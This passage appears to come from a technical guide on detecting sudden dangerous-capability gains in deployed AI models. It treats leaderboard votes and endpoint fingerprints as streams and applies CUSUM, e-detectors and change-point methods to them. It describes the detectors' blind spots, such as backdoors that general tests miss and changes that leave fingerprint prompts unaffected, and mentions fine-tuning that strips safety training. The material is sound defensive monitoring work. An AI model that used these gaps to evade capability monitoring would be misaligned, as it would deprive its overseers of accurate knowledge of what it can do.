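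Those 3 points are well within the margin of error, so an ordinary leaderboard operator could stop investigating. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has to continue, because the entire rating change in the running example is smaller than 3 points. The next step is to test the model on new private prompts from the domain of concern and compare it with its earlier version, or with the reference models if the developer no longer offers that version. The comparison should be blind, with the answers in random order. This test should start on the day of the alarm, because the other checks may take weeks and, if the gain is real, users already have access to it.

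## Test a stream of comparisons for a sudden change

The evaluator who investigated the 14-point rise made only one comparison, between two fortnights of votes. A monitor has to repeat such comparisons for as long as the model is in use, and each repetition adds another chance of mistaking random variation for a real change.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. That holds only if the evaluator runs the test once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the error rates for researchers who test accumulating data at regular intervals and stop at the first significant result:

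| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level at each look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |
| No limit | 100% | none |

A team that tests once a week reaches 100 looks in just under two years. The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly for wins and losses than for the continuous measurements in this table. In *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, Ludbrook reproduces figures for testing after every pair. The chance of a false alarm within 100 pairs is 23% for wins and losses and 37% for continuous data. One reason for the difference is that the earliest looks can't produce an alarm, since even five straight wins have a two-sided p-value of 6%.

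The correction in the last column can change a test's conclusion. Pocock applied it to a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. At the fifth, the p-value was below 5% but above the corrected threshold of 1.58%, so Pocock judged the advantage of one drug combination interesting but inconclusive.

This correction works only if the researchers decide beforehand how many times they will test the data, but monitoring has no planned end. Testing all the data collected so far also lets old votes dilute new ones, as refitting a Bradley-Terry model does. Change-point detection methods avoid both problems.

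### How CUSUM works

CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence that a change has happened and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. The evaluator first chooses two win rates, p₀ for the unchanged model and p₁ for the changed one. In the running example, these are 50% and 80% on tasks that depend on the dangerous ability.

A win is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if the model has changed as it is if the model hasn't. A loss is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. These are likelihood ratios. Their natural logarithms can be added up, so each win scores +0.470 and each loss scores −0.916. After each comparison,

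new total = max(0, old total + score).

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Here are ten invented outcomes:

| Comparison | Result | Score | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | +0.470 | 0.470 |
| 2 | Loss | −0.916 | 0 |
| 3 | Loss | −0.916 | 0 |
| 4 | Win | +0.470 | 0.470 |
| 5 | Win | +0.470 | 0.940 |
| 6 | Win | +0.470 | 1.410 |
| 7 | Loss | −0.916 | 0.494 |
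| 8 | Win | +0.470 | 0.964 |
| 9 | Win | +0.470 | 1.434 |
| 10 | Win | +0.470 | 1.904 |

The total was last at zero after the third comparison, so if the model did change, the best guess is that it changed at the fourth. The seven results from the fourth onward are e^1.904, or about 6.7, times as likely under an 80% win rate as under 50%, which is weak evidence of a change. With the threshold of 13.8 that the running example will use, even an unbroken run of wins would take 30 comparisons to raise an alarm.

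The reset matters because an unchanged model's scores average −0.223. Without the reset, the sum after 1,000 unchanged comparisons would be about −223, and a changed model would need more than 1,100 comparisons to bring the sum back to zero.

The score for each result should depend on the opponent's strength. If the rating gap is d and the suspected gain is 241 points, the evaluator calculates p₀ from d and p₁ from d + 241. Beating an opponent 200 points weaker scores 0.20, because the model would probably have won without the gain, while beating one 200 points stronger scores 0.84 (author's calculations). The R function documented in Höhle's *categoricalCUSUM* runs CUSUM on several kinds of categorical data, including Bradley-Terry comparisons. Li, Wang and Rinaldo, in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, note that Höhle studied the method numerically, without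 theoretical guarantees. Their own method locates changes after the fact when many competitors may have changed, which is a harder problem than watching one model.

An evaluator can also use a running Elo rating as a detector by raising an alarm when the rating crosses a limit. With fixed opponents, the rating behaves much like an exponentially weighted moving average, a standard tool in industrial quality control. But K sets how quickly the rating discounts old results, whereas CUSUM keeps everything since its last reset.

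### Average run length and worst-case delay

A lower threshold catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated measurements whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation. The rise is invisible in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations after it happened, but with a threshold of 1 it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

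The average run length is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The false-alarm rate is one divided by that number. The detection delay is harder to define, because it depends on when the change occurs and on the results just before it. If CUSUM is at 5 when the model changes, the alarm will come sooner than if it is at zero.

Lorden's 1971 definition takes the average delay for the worst possible change point and the worst possible results before it. Pollak's less pessimistic version averages over the earlier results, given that no alarm has sounded. Xie and colleagues note that the two are equal for CUSUM, and that it is enough to calculate the delay for a change at the start, when the total is zero.

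Lorden proved that when the average run length is very long, no method can have a worst-case delay much shorter than CUSUM's (*Beyond boundaries*, a 2024 review of Lorden's work). In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at any given average run length. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

The first step in deriving the approximate delay is to choose a threshold. If the model hasn't changed, the likelihood ratio from any given starting point has at most a 1-in-γ chance of ever reaching γ. CUSUM starts again at each reset, so it needs at least γ starts on average to produce a false alarm, and each start uses at least one comparison. A threshold of log γ on the logarithmic scale therefore guarantees an average run length of at least γ comparisons.

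The second step is to work out how fast the total rises after the change. Its average rise per comparison is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation provides, on average, that the new distribution has replaced the old:

D = p₁ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

For a change from 50% to 80%, D = 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. Dividing the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb gives

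detection delay ≈ log(average run length) / D.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. Raising the average run length from a million to a billion makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but lengthens the delay by only half. The size of the change affects the delay much more, because near an even win rate D is about twice the square of the change. If the change is a tenth as large, detection takes 100 times as many comparisons.

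### Delays in the running example

Suppose the evaluator accepts an average of one false alarm per million comparisons. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Across all votes, the model's win rate rises from 50% to 50.3%, so D is 2 × 0.003² = 0.000018. Dividing 13.8 by D gives a delay of about 768,000 votes. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 1,100 votes a week, detection would take 13 years.

If the evaluator can tag the 1% of votes that depend on the ability, the detector can ignore the rest. Each comparison then provides 0.01 × 0.193 = 0.00193 units of evidence on average, and the delay falls to about 7,200 votes. If the tasks are chosen so that every comparison depends on the ability, the delay is 72 comparisons.

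These figures use the simple formula, which is accurate only when the average run length is very long compared with 1/D. On the whole stream, 1/D is about 56,000, so an average run length of a million votes isn't long enough. A threshold of 13.8 would produce a false alarm only about once in 55 billion votes, far less often than the evaluator asked for. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) re-examines Lorden's result for a similar difficulty, in which changes become harder to distinguish as the required run length grows.

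For small changes near an even win rate, a better approximation is

average run length ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/D and delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h)/D.

For the whole stream, these formulas give a threshold of about 3.1 and a delay of about 119,000 votes. For the other two cases, a simplified CUSUM allows an exact calculation of the delay. It adds one point for a win and subtracts two for a loss, nearly the same ratio as the original scores, and raises an alarm at 16 points on tagged votes and 25 on targeted tasks. All figures are the author's calculations and assume independent votes, equal opponents and no ties.

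| What the detector uses | Delay by the simple formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, untagged | 768,000 | 119,000 |
| All votes, with relevant ones tagged | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| Targeted tasks | 72 | 59 |

Tuning helps most in the worst case, but collecting 119,000 votes on one model would still take about two years. Tagging helps far more than tuning. Without tags, halving the domain share quadruples the delay given by the simple formula, but with tags it only doubles the delay.

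The tags needn't be perfect. If a classifier finds every relevant prompt but also tags as many irrelevant ones, the win rate among tagged votes rises from 50% to 65%, and the simple formula gives a delay of about 15,000 votes. The classifier should see only the prompt. If it also sees the answers, it may tag a prompt as a hacking request because one model answered it like a hacker, so the change would affect which votes the test counts.

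If the evaluator knows when the model may have changed, a single fixed-size test of the later votes is enough, which is easier than detecting a change at an unknown time. At the 5% level, with 80% power to detect the gain, this test needs about 172,000 votes on the whole stream. On targeted tasks it needs only 18 comparisons, with 13 or more wins counting as a detection (author's calculations, for a one-sided test against a known 50% baseline).

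Running the larger test on consecutive blocks of 172,000 votes would give a false alarm about every 3.4 million votes. The average delay would be about 215,000 votes or slightly more, because one test in five misses the change and the evaluator has to wait for the next block. CUSUM with the same average time between false alarms has a delay of about 179,000 votes and doesn't depend on where the blocks begin (author's calculations). The fixed test is better right after an announced release, when the date is known and 18 comparisons may be enough.

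### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM's scores depend on the new win rate the evaluator expects, and a bad guess can make it miss a real gain. Scores designed for a rise to 80% average less than zero if the true new rate is 65%, so the total keeps returning to zero even though the model has improved substantially. Scores designed for a rise to 60% work for every larger gain, but they are slow to detect large ones. The table shows the author's calculations, which use the simple formula and a threshold of 13.8 on targeted tasks.

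| True new win rate | Scores designed for 80% | Scores designed for 60% | Both, with equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No steady rise | 686 | 721 |
| 65% | No steady rise | 342 | 359 |
| 80% | 72 | 136 | 75 |

The last column comes from a mixture, which averages the likelihood ratios for several possible changes before taking the logarithm. Weighting two designs equally adds at most log 2, or 0.7, to the height the statistic must climb, and the mixture is still nearly as fast as the better design in each row. Ten equally weighted designs would add at most log 10, or 2.3.

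The other common solution is the generalised likelihood ratio. For every possible starting point of the change, it finds the new win rate that best fits the results since then. It raises an alarm if any of these new rates fits those results sufficiently better than the old rate does. The evaluator doesn't have to choose candidate rates beforehand, but the calculation grows as the data accumulate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that a common remedy is to use only a recent window of data, but that the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change.

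For this kind of monitoring, a mixture of a few CUSUM designs is usually easier to explain and check. The smallest gain the mixture is designed to detect should be the smallest that would change a safety decision. Including even smaller gains barely reduces the detector's theoretical performance, but it makes the detector sensitive to the small drifts in prompts and voters described earlier.

### When the date is partly known

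The timing of changes to served systems is partly predictable. A developer may publish a changelog, retire an old version on an announced date, or tend to update its models on the same day of the week. Shiryaev's method uses this knowledge and the comparison results to calculate the probability that the change has already happened.

Suppose a developer announces an update, and the evaluator gives it a 20% chance of containing the dangerous gain, or odds of 1 to 4. The new version then wins eight of its first ten targeted comparisons. This result is 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9 times as likely if the gain is real as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 6.9 raises the probability to 63% (author's calculation). That could justify more tests the same day, although a CUSUM given the same ten results would be far below its threshold.

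When no date is more likely than any other, the evaluator can use the Shiryaev-Roberts method instead, which is the limit of Shiryaev's as the chance of a change at any given moment approaches zero. It adds the likelihood ratios from every possible starting point, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. The update is

R_new = (1 + R_old) × likelihood ratio of the latest result.

For the ten outcomes in the table above, R ends at about 29. A threshold of one million guarantees an average run length of at least one million. Xie and colleagues report that Shiryaev-Roberts, like CUSUM, has nearly the shortest possible delay when the average run length is very long. In practice, the choice between them matters much less than whether the votes are relevant.

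### When the model of the data is doubtful

All these guarantees assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of results before the change. Real votes depend on who is voting, what was asked before and which opponents are available. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for a change in how the next observation depends on earlier ones, instead of assuming that observations are independent.

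A betting argument gives guarantees under weaker assumptions. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the model will win each comparison. A win multiplies the money by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, the same numbers as the likelihood ratios in CUSUM. The average multiplier is 1 if the model's chance of winning is 50%, and less than 1 if the chance is lower. So the gambler can't expect to profit as long as the model's chance of winning each comparison is at most 50%, whatever the earlier results were.

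The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, no matter when one stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a process ever reaches 1/α when nothing has changed is at most α. An evaluator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if they check after every vote indefinitely. This guarantee doesn't require the votes to be independent.

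A single long bet detects late changes poorly, though. After 100 comparisons with an unchanged model, the gambler has typically lost almost everything and has to win it back once the model changes. Shin and colleagues' e-detectors solve this by starting a new one-unit bet before every observation and adding up the money in all the bets. With the multipliers above, this total follows the same update as Shiryaev-Roberts.

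Formally, a process M is an e-detector if, when nothing has changed, the expected value of M at τ is at most the expected value of τ for every rule for stopping at some time τ. If the evaluator stops when M reaches one million, the expected time to a false alarm is therefore at least one million. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the evaluator can again combine bets designed for several sizes of change.

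Shin and colleagues tested this on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores from 2010–11 to 2017–18. They defined the unchanged team as one whose average points difference was −1 or worse, and looked for a rise above +1. They assumed only that no game's difference would exceed 80 points. They set the detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014. An evaluator could apply the same method to the margins by which an AI model wins, without knowing their exact distribution.

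An e-detector relies on weaker assumptions, but a change in what users ask can still set it off, so the evaluator has to rule out the causes in the previous section.

### Estimated baselines, ties and repeat voters

The old win rate is an estimate. On the whole stream, a baseline estimated from 111,000 votes has a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, half the change in the running example. If the true old rate is 50.15% and the evaluator assumes 50%, the tuned CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 266,000 votes instead of every million.

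Targeted tasks are less sensitive to errors in the baseline, but still affected. A baseline estimated from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the true rate is that much higher than assumed, the average run length falls from a million to about 380,000. A simple protection is to use the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval as the baseline, which here is 52.6%. By the simple formula, this lengthens the delay from 72 comparisons to 85 (author's calculations). Another protection is to run the detector on the difference between the served system and a reference model tested alongside it.

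Ties provide evidence if their frequency changes. In an invented example, 30% of comparisons are ties before the change and 15% afterwards, while the model's win rate in the other comparisons rises from 50% to 80%. A CUSUM that discards ties takes 84 comparisons to detect the change. One that gives ties their own score, the logarithm of 0.15/0.30, takes 61 (author's calculations, by the simple formula). Höhle's software can fit models with ordered outcomes such as loss, tie and win. If the evaluator doesn't trust the estimated frequency of ties, the betting method can count a tie as half a win, which leaves the gambler's money unchanged when the baseline is 50%.

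Votes from the same person are a more serious problem because they tend to be correlated. One enthusiast may submit 200 hacking prompts in an evening and prefer the same style every time. If each user casts ten votes, and any two votes from the same user have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the total is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times what it would be with independent votes. Dividing the scores by 1.45 roughly restores the false-alarm rate but raises the delay from 72 comparisons to about 104 (author's calculation).

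An e-detector doesn't remove this problem on its own. After an enthusiast's first ten votes, the chance that the model wins the eleventh may be well above 50% even though the model hasn't changed, which breaks the assumption behind the bet. The evaluator can average each user's votes over a day and use the average as one observation between 0 and 1. This loses some information but prevents one person from setting off the alarm.

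### Tests of served language models

Published work on served models has mostly looked for any change in behaviour rather than a gain in one ability. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies in which deployed models and commercial interfaces changed without notice. Some changes have gone undetected for weeks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

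In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe the closest published match to the betting approach. They send the same prompts to an original model and a possibly changed one, score both answers for a chosen behaviour and bet on the difference. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the next one. The evaluator can set a tolerance so that the test ignores small differences.

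Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of the versions closest to the original, using up to 2,000 samples at the 5% level. Versions that differed more needed fewer samples to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when the model hadn't changed. In a translation experiment, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger multilingual model, Aya-23-8B, in nearly all runs after only 100 samples.

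This is encouraging for targeted monitoring, because the evaluator could score hacking tasks instead of toxicity or translation. But Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors, that may not appear in general testing. The test also checks whether two given versions differ, so an evaluator who wants to monitor a model indefinitely would have to restart the bets, as an e-detector does.

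Other tests measure how a model's output varies rather than how good its answers are. Chauvin and colleagues search for "border inputs", short prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature setting, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token, a tiny change in its weights can change which of the two it picks. Their method sends five such prompts three times each and compares the first tokens with 50 earlier samples per prompt.

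The method was tested on nine open-weight models altered by fine-tuning, pruning or noise. Given a random changed case and a random unchanged one, it gives the changed case the higher score about 90% of the time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also uses only the output was right 61% of the time at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 88%. After a single step of fine-tuning, the method was still right 87% of the time.

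Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) once a day for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes, counting only those with steady outputs for at least four days before and after. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven lack direct confirmation, so the trial doesn't establish a false-alarm rate. The four-day rule also delays detection, so the method suits finding changes afterwards more than raising a real-time alarm.

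*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a system designed for continuous use. It sends 800 short requests to an endpoint, converts the answers into numerical vectors and compares them with an earlier set. It gets a p-value by shuffling the two sets together many times and checking how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. It then accumulates the evidence from successive checks with e-values, the building blocks of e-processes.

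In trials with hourly checks, Stability Monitor detected changes in model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. All checks use the same baseline until an alarm, so an unrepresentative baseline could bias them all in the same direction.

On real services, the results depended heavily on the provider. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 service raised an alarm, while the service run by the model's creator, Moonshot, was completely stable. An alarm on another provider, Parasail, was correct but had nothing to do with a new ability. Parasail confirmed in December that the alarm had coincided with a switch of hardware provider after a machine failed.

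Two further tests need more access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to its first token, which only some providers reveal. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks whether a provider is serving the open-weight model it advertises or a cheaper compressed version. Evaluators have no authentic copy of a closed model, so this test doesn't help with one.

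For dangerous capabilities, these fingerprints are most useful for finding the date of a change. They can't distinguish a new hacking skill from a hardware change, and they would trigger constant alarms if the provider's system were always fluctuating. But on a stable endpoint, the evaluator can use an alarm to decide when to run the 18-comparison test on hacking tasks. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a developer could give the model better tools for some requests without altering its answers to the fingerprint prompts. The evaluator should therefore keep running the targeted CUSUM even when the fingerprints show no change.

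## Find which model changed when many ratings move

The detectors in the previous section track one model and assume its opponents stay the same. On a real leaderboard, developers may update several models in the same month, and a change in one model affects the results of every model it is compared with.

### One model's gain can look like other models' losses

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are equally good at hacking tasks, and A then gains 241 points, as in the running example.

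| Contest | First model's win rate before | First model's win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 80% |
| A against C | 50% | 80% |
| B against C | 50% | 50% |

B hasn't changed, but if all pairs meet equally often, its overall win rate falls from 50% to 35%. A test that watches only B would report a loss of 108 points. The full table doesn't settle the matter either, because Bradley-Terry ratings describe only differences. These three accounts predict exactly the same win rates:

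| Account | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A improved | +241 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C both declined | 0 | −241 | −241 |
| The leaderboard holds its average constant | +161 | −80 | −80 |

The reverse case is a bigger problem when monitoring for dangerous gains. If A's developer makes A refuse hacking tasks, B and C win more often and seem to have become better hackers. The stricter safeguards on Fable 5 in July could have had this effect on its opponents in coding contests.

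The problem is worst on small leaderboards, and leaderboards for dangerous tasks are likely to be small. If each of the three models plays 100 contests a week, A wins 30 more than expected and B wins 15 fewer. The standard deviation from chance is only 5 wins, so B's results look alarming too. Among 20 models that meet equally often, A still wins 30 more than expected, but each opponent wins only 1.6 fewer (author's calculations). Comparing each model's wins with its expected wins is therefore a good first check on a large leaderboard, as long as few models changed and no pair meets unusually often.

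### Run a separate detector for each suspect

*Online Change-Point Detection in Categorical Time Series* (Höhle, 2010) extends CUSUM to the full Bradley-Terry model. The evaluator estimates all the ratings from a stable period, then specifies which ratings might change and by how much. Each new result then adds its log-likelihood ratio to the running sum, as in the single-model CUSUM.

Höhle tried this on six German football clubs, using the results before 1990 as the stable period. The detector was set to detect a fall of 0.5 in Bayern München's strength on the log-odds scale, or about 87 Elo points. Such a fall would have reduced Bayern's chance of beating VfB Stuttgart at home from 74% to 64%. With a threshold of 2.681, the average run length with no change in strength was about 100 seasons, and the detector raised no alarm up to 2009. The lack of an alarm isn't strong evidence that Bayern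 never declined, because the club played only ten of these matches a season. At that rate, a real fall would have taken eight or nine seasons to trigger an alarm (author's calculation).

Höhle fixed Stuttgart's strength at zero to set the scale. If Stuttgart had improved, every other club would have seemed to decline. The detector also assumes the opponents keep their old ratings, so watching a single club doesn't solve the problem of the three models.

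Running one detector for each possible change helps identify which model changed, because the detectors predict different results for comparisons that don't involve A. The table shows the average evidence each detector would accumulate per comparison if A had gained 241 points (author's calculations, assuming all pairs are compared equally often).

| Change the detector looks for | Average evidence per comparison |
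|---|---|
| A gained 241 points | +0.13 |
| Only B lost 241 points | −0.01 |
| Only C lost 241 points | −0.01 |
| Only B gained 241 points | −0.29 |

Only the first total climbs steadily. The contests between B and C rule out a decline in B, because C would then have started beating it. Running more detectors also produces more false alarms. With 20 detectors, raising each threshold by log 20, or 3.0, keeps the combined false alarm rate at about its former level and lengthens the detection delay by about a fifth.

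This approach fails if most of the models change together. Suppose A and B both gain 241 points. They still win half of their contests with each other, and both now beat C 80% of the time. The score for detecting a gain by A falls by 0.01 per comparison and triggers no alarm. The score for detecting a loss by C rises by 0.13 per comparison and eventually triggers one, so the evaluator would investigate C, the only model that hadn't changed.

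### Date the changes across the whole leaderboard

An evaluator who doesn't know how many models changed, or when, can fit all the ratings at once using Li and colleagues' method for estimating when ratings change. The method assumes that all ratings stay constant between an unknown number of change points, and that any number of ratings can jump at each change point.

Adding change points always improves the fit, so the method adds a fixed penalty for each segment. Suppose a model wins 50 of its first 100 contests against a fixed opponent and 80 of the next 100. A single rating for the whole period gives a negative log-likelihood (a measure of misfit) of 129.5. Separate ratings for the two halves reduce it to 119.4. The method therefore keeps the change point if the penalty is below 10.1. Li and colleagues choose the penalty by fitting the odd-numbered comparisons and checking how well the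 result predicts the even-numbered ones.

Dynamic programming estimates the dates of the changes without trying every combination, which would take far too long. It works through the comparisons in order. At each one, it finds the best way to divide the data so far, reusing the answers for all earlier points. A refinement step then improves each estimated date by looking for the best single split in a window around it. The window starts a third of the way from the previous change point to the estimated date, and ends two-thirds of the way from that date to the next change point.

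When all pairs meet equally often, Li and colleagues' bound on the dating error, counted in comparisons, is proportional to

n² × log(nT) / (p² × κ²).

Here n is the number of models, T is the number of comparisons, and p is a lower limit on any model's chance of beating any other. κ² is the sum of all the models' squared rating changes. Halving the size of a change or doubling the number of models therefore quadruples the bound. Lopsided contests also raise the bound, so very weak old models help little in finding when a change happened.

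The guarantee holds only if the change points are far enough apart, although their spacing doesn't appear in the bound. The required distance also scales with 1/κ². In the running example, the gain is 241 points on targeted tasks and 2.1 on the whole leaderboard, so the whole leaderboard would need about 13,000 times as many comparisons between changes (author's calculation).

The last factor is the comparison graph, which records which models are compared with each other. If 20 models are arranged in a ring and each is compared only with its two neighbours, the bound is about 460 times as large as when every pair is compared (author's calculation). The bound describes a worst case, so the real loss of accuracy may be smaller, but a leaderboard that rarely compares models from different groups will give poor estimates of when changes happened.

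In simulations with 10 to 100 models and 500 to 2,000 comparisons between changes, the method found the right number of changes in all 100 trials of each setting. Its estimates of when the changes happened were off by an average of 9 to 13 comparisons. A competing method based on likelihood ratios found the right number in only 40 to 79 trials in three of the four settings. But these changes were easy to detect, because each one reversed or rearranged the ranking of all the models.

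Li and colleagues also tested smaller changes, with 20 models and 800 comparisons between changes:

| Share of models whose ratings were shuffled | Average dating error | Trials with the right number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 comparisons | 100 of 100 |
| 75% | 114 | 91 |
| 50% | 363 | 67 |

A 241-point gain by one model is a much smaller change than any of these, with a κ² about a fifth of that in the last row. With 800 comparisons on each side of the change, the improved model takes part in only 80 per side, so splitting the data there improves the fit by about 8 units. Refitting 19 free ratings improves the fit by about 9.5 units on average even when nothing has changed (author's calculations). The method is therefore poorly suited to finding one dangerous model among many harmless ones. A detector that lets only one rating move is much less affected by chance variation.

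Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, replace the tuned penalty with the minimum description length, which selects the description of the data that takes the least space to store. Each extra segment adds a new date and a new set of ratings to store. The ratings can also depend on known features of the competitors. Han and Lee search for the change dates with PELT, which saves time by discarding dates that can no longer be the best.

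In Han and Lee's simulations without such features, their method found the right number of changes in 96% to 100% of trials, against 69% to 93% for Li and colleagues' method. The simulations had 10 to 50 competitors and 400 to 650 comparisons between changes. Han and Lee suggest that the older method does worse when its penalty is hard to tune. But their own criterion needs many comparisons to detect a gain by a single model. If one model among 20 gained 241 points, the criterion would accept the change only with about 5,000 comparisons before it and 5,000 after, about 500 of each involving that model (author's calculation, assuming equal opponents and no extra features).

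Both groups analysed the same 24 basketball teams from the 1980–81 season to 2015–16. Li and colleagues found seven change points, Han and Lee found nine, and the competing method in Li and colleagues' tests found four, so the number of changes detected depends on the method. The dates matched well-known events, but this is weak confirmation because so many notable things happen in 36 years of basketball.

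The basketball data also show how hard it can be to tell which team changed. All three methods place a change in 1998 or 1999, around Michael Jordan's retirement from the Chicago Bulls. In Li and colleagues' ratings, the Bulls fall by about 373 Elo points, from first place to last. Because the average stays at zero, this fall alone lifts every other team by about 16 points. Yet the Dallas Mavericks rise by 289 points and the Sacramento Kings by 202 (author's calculations from the published ratings). Those teams must have changed too, perhaps gradually over the following seasons, but a model with shared change points assigns all the movement to one date.

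Li and colleagues leave live detection to future work. An evaluator could rerun their method every week, but repeated testing would produce more false alarms. The method is also slow. A simulation with 100 models and 8,000 comparisons took nearly seven minutes on a two-core machine, and the number of segments to fit grows with the square of the number of possible change dates. Allowing changes only between days would keep that number manageable, at 66,795 for a year.

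### Methods that assume gradual change

Most rating methods that let ratings change over time assume that competitors improve or decline gradually. They track a chess player's career well but smooth out sudden changes.

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li et al., 2020) estimates the ratings for each date by giving the most weight to comparisons close to it, before and after. This technique, kernel smoothing, can rate a team even in a week when it doesn't play. The theory assumes a limit on how fast win rates can change, which a sudden jump exceeds. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 days, a 241-point jump appears as a gain of 33 points a month before it happens, 108 points on the day and 193 points a month later (author's calculations). On a chart, the model would appear to have been improving for weeks before its developer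 changed it.

A related method penalises differences between a model's ratings in successive periods. Bong, Li and Shrotriya, in *Efficient Estimation of Distribution-free dynamics in the Bradley-Terry Model*, found that squaring the differences gives the smoothest curves, while using their absolute size gives flat stretches separated by jumps. A squared penalty is ten times larger for one jump of 241 points than for ten steps of 24.1, so it pushes the fit towards the steps, whereas an absolute penalty is the same for both. The absolute penalty is therefore the better choice for a chart meant to show sudden changes.

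Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed in the 1990s, is closer to Elo. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) criticises Elo for treating all ratings as equally precise. Glicko gives each player a rating deviation, which measures the uncertainty in the rating. A larger deviation leads to larger updates. The deviation shrinks as results come in and grows again with time.

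Glicko-2 adds a volatility for each player, which describes how much that player's true strength tends to move in one period. For opponents with precisely known ratings, the update after each period is

change in rating = φ² × (wins − expected wins), with 1/φ² = 1/(φ₀² + σ²) + 1/v.

Here φ₀ and φ are the old and new deviations, σ is the volatility, and v is the variance of an estimate based on the new results alone. The units are log-odds, and one unit is about 174 Elo points. If the results differ from the predicted results by more than φ₀ and v account for, Glicko-2 raises σ, which makes the rating move faster. A constant, τ, limits how quickly σ can change. The notes in gno.land's published Glicko-2 code recommend a τ between 0.3 and 1.2.

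The choice of τ matters a lot after a jump. The table shows results for a model that gains 241 points and plays 100 contests a week against fixed opponents at its old level. The author's calculations start from a volatility of 0.06 and ignore chance variation.

| Weeks after the jump | Gain shown with fixed volatility | Gain shown by Glicko-2 with τ = 0.5 | Gain shown by Glicko-2 with τ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
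| 1 | 54 | 57 | 163 |
| 2 | 94 | 102 | 216 |
| 3 | 125 | 136 | 232 |
| 4 | 149 | 163 | 238 |

The volatility term adds almost nothing in the first week at the cautious setting. At the loose setting, the rating covers two-thirds of the jump immediately, but a lucky week can also raise volatility. A sharp rise in volatility could prompt an investigation, but a loss of ability could cause it as easily as a gain, and Glicko-2 has no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

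Whole-history rating also treats strength as drifting at random, but it recalculates every player's entire past. Coulom (2008) reports that it predicts results better than Elo, Glicko and several other methods, and that adding a game takes less than a thousandth of a second. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2007) similarly links each year's estimate of a player's skill to the estimates for the years before and after. In both methods, later results change earlier ratings. With the same drift as in the fixed-volatility column above, the whole-history rating for the week before the jump would eventually include about 95 of the 241 points (author's calculation). The method is therefore a poor way to date an update, though it records long-term strength well.

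The next table compares the methods when one of 20 models gains 241 points on targeted tasks (author's calculations, except for the second row).

| Method | Live alarm? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A CUSUM for each model | Yes | About 870 comparisons after the change, 87 of them with the changed model |
| Li and colleagues | No, dates changes afterwards | Unreliable with 800 comparisons between changes, even when half the models moved |
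| Han and Lee | No, dates changes afterwards | About 5,000 comparisons on each side |
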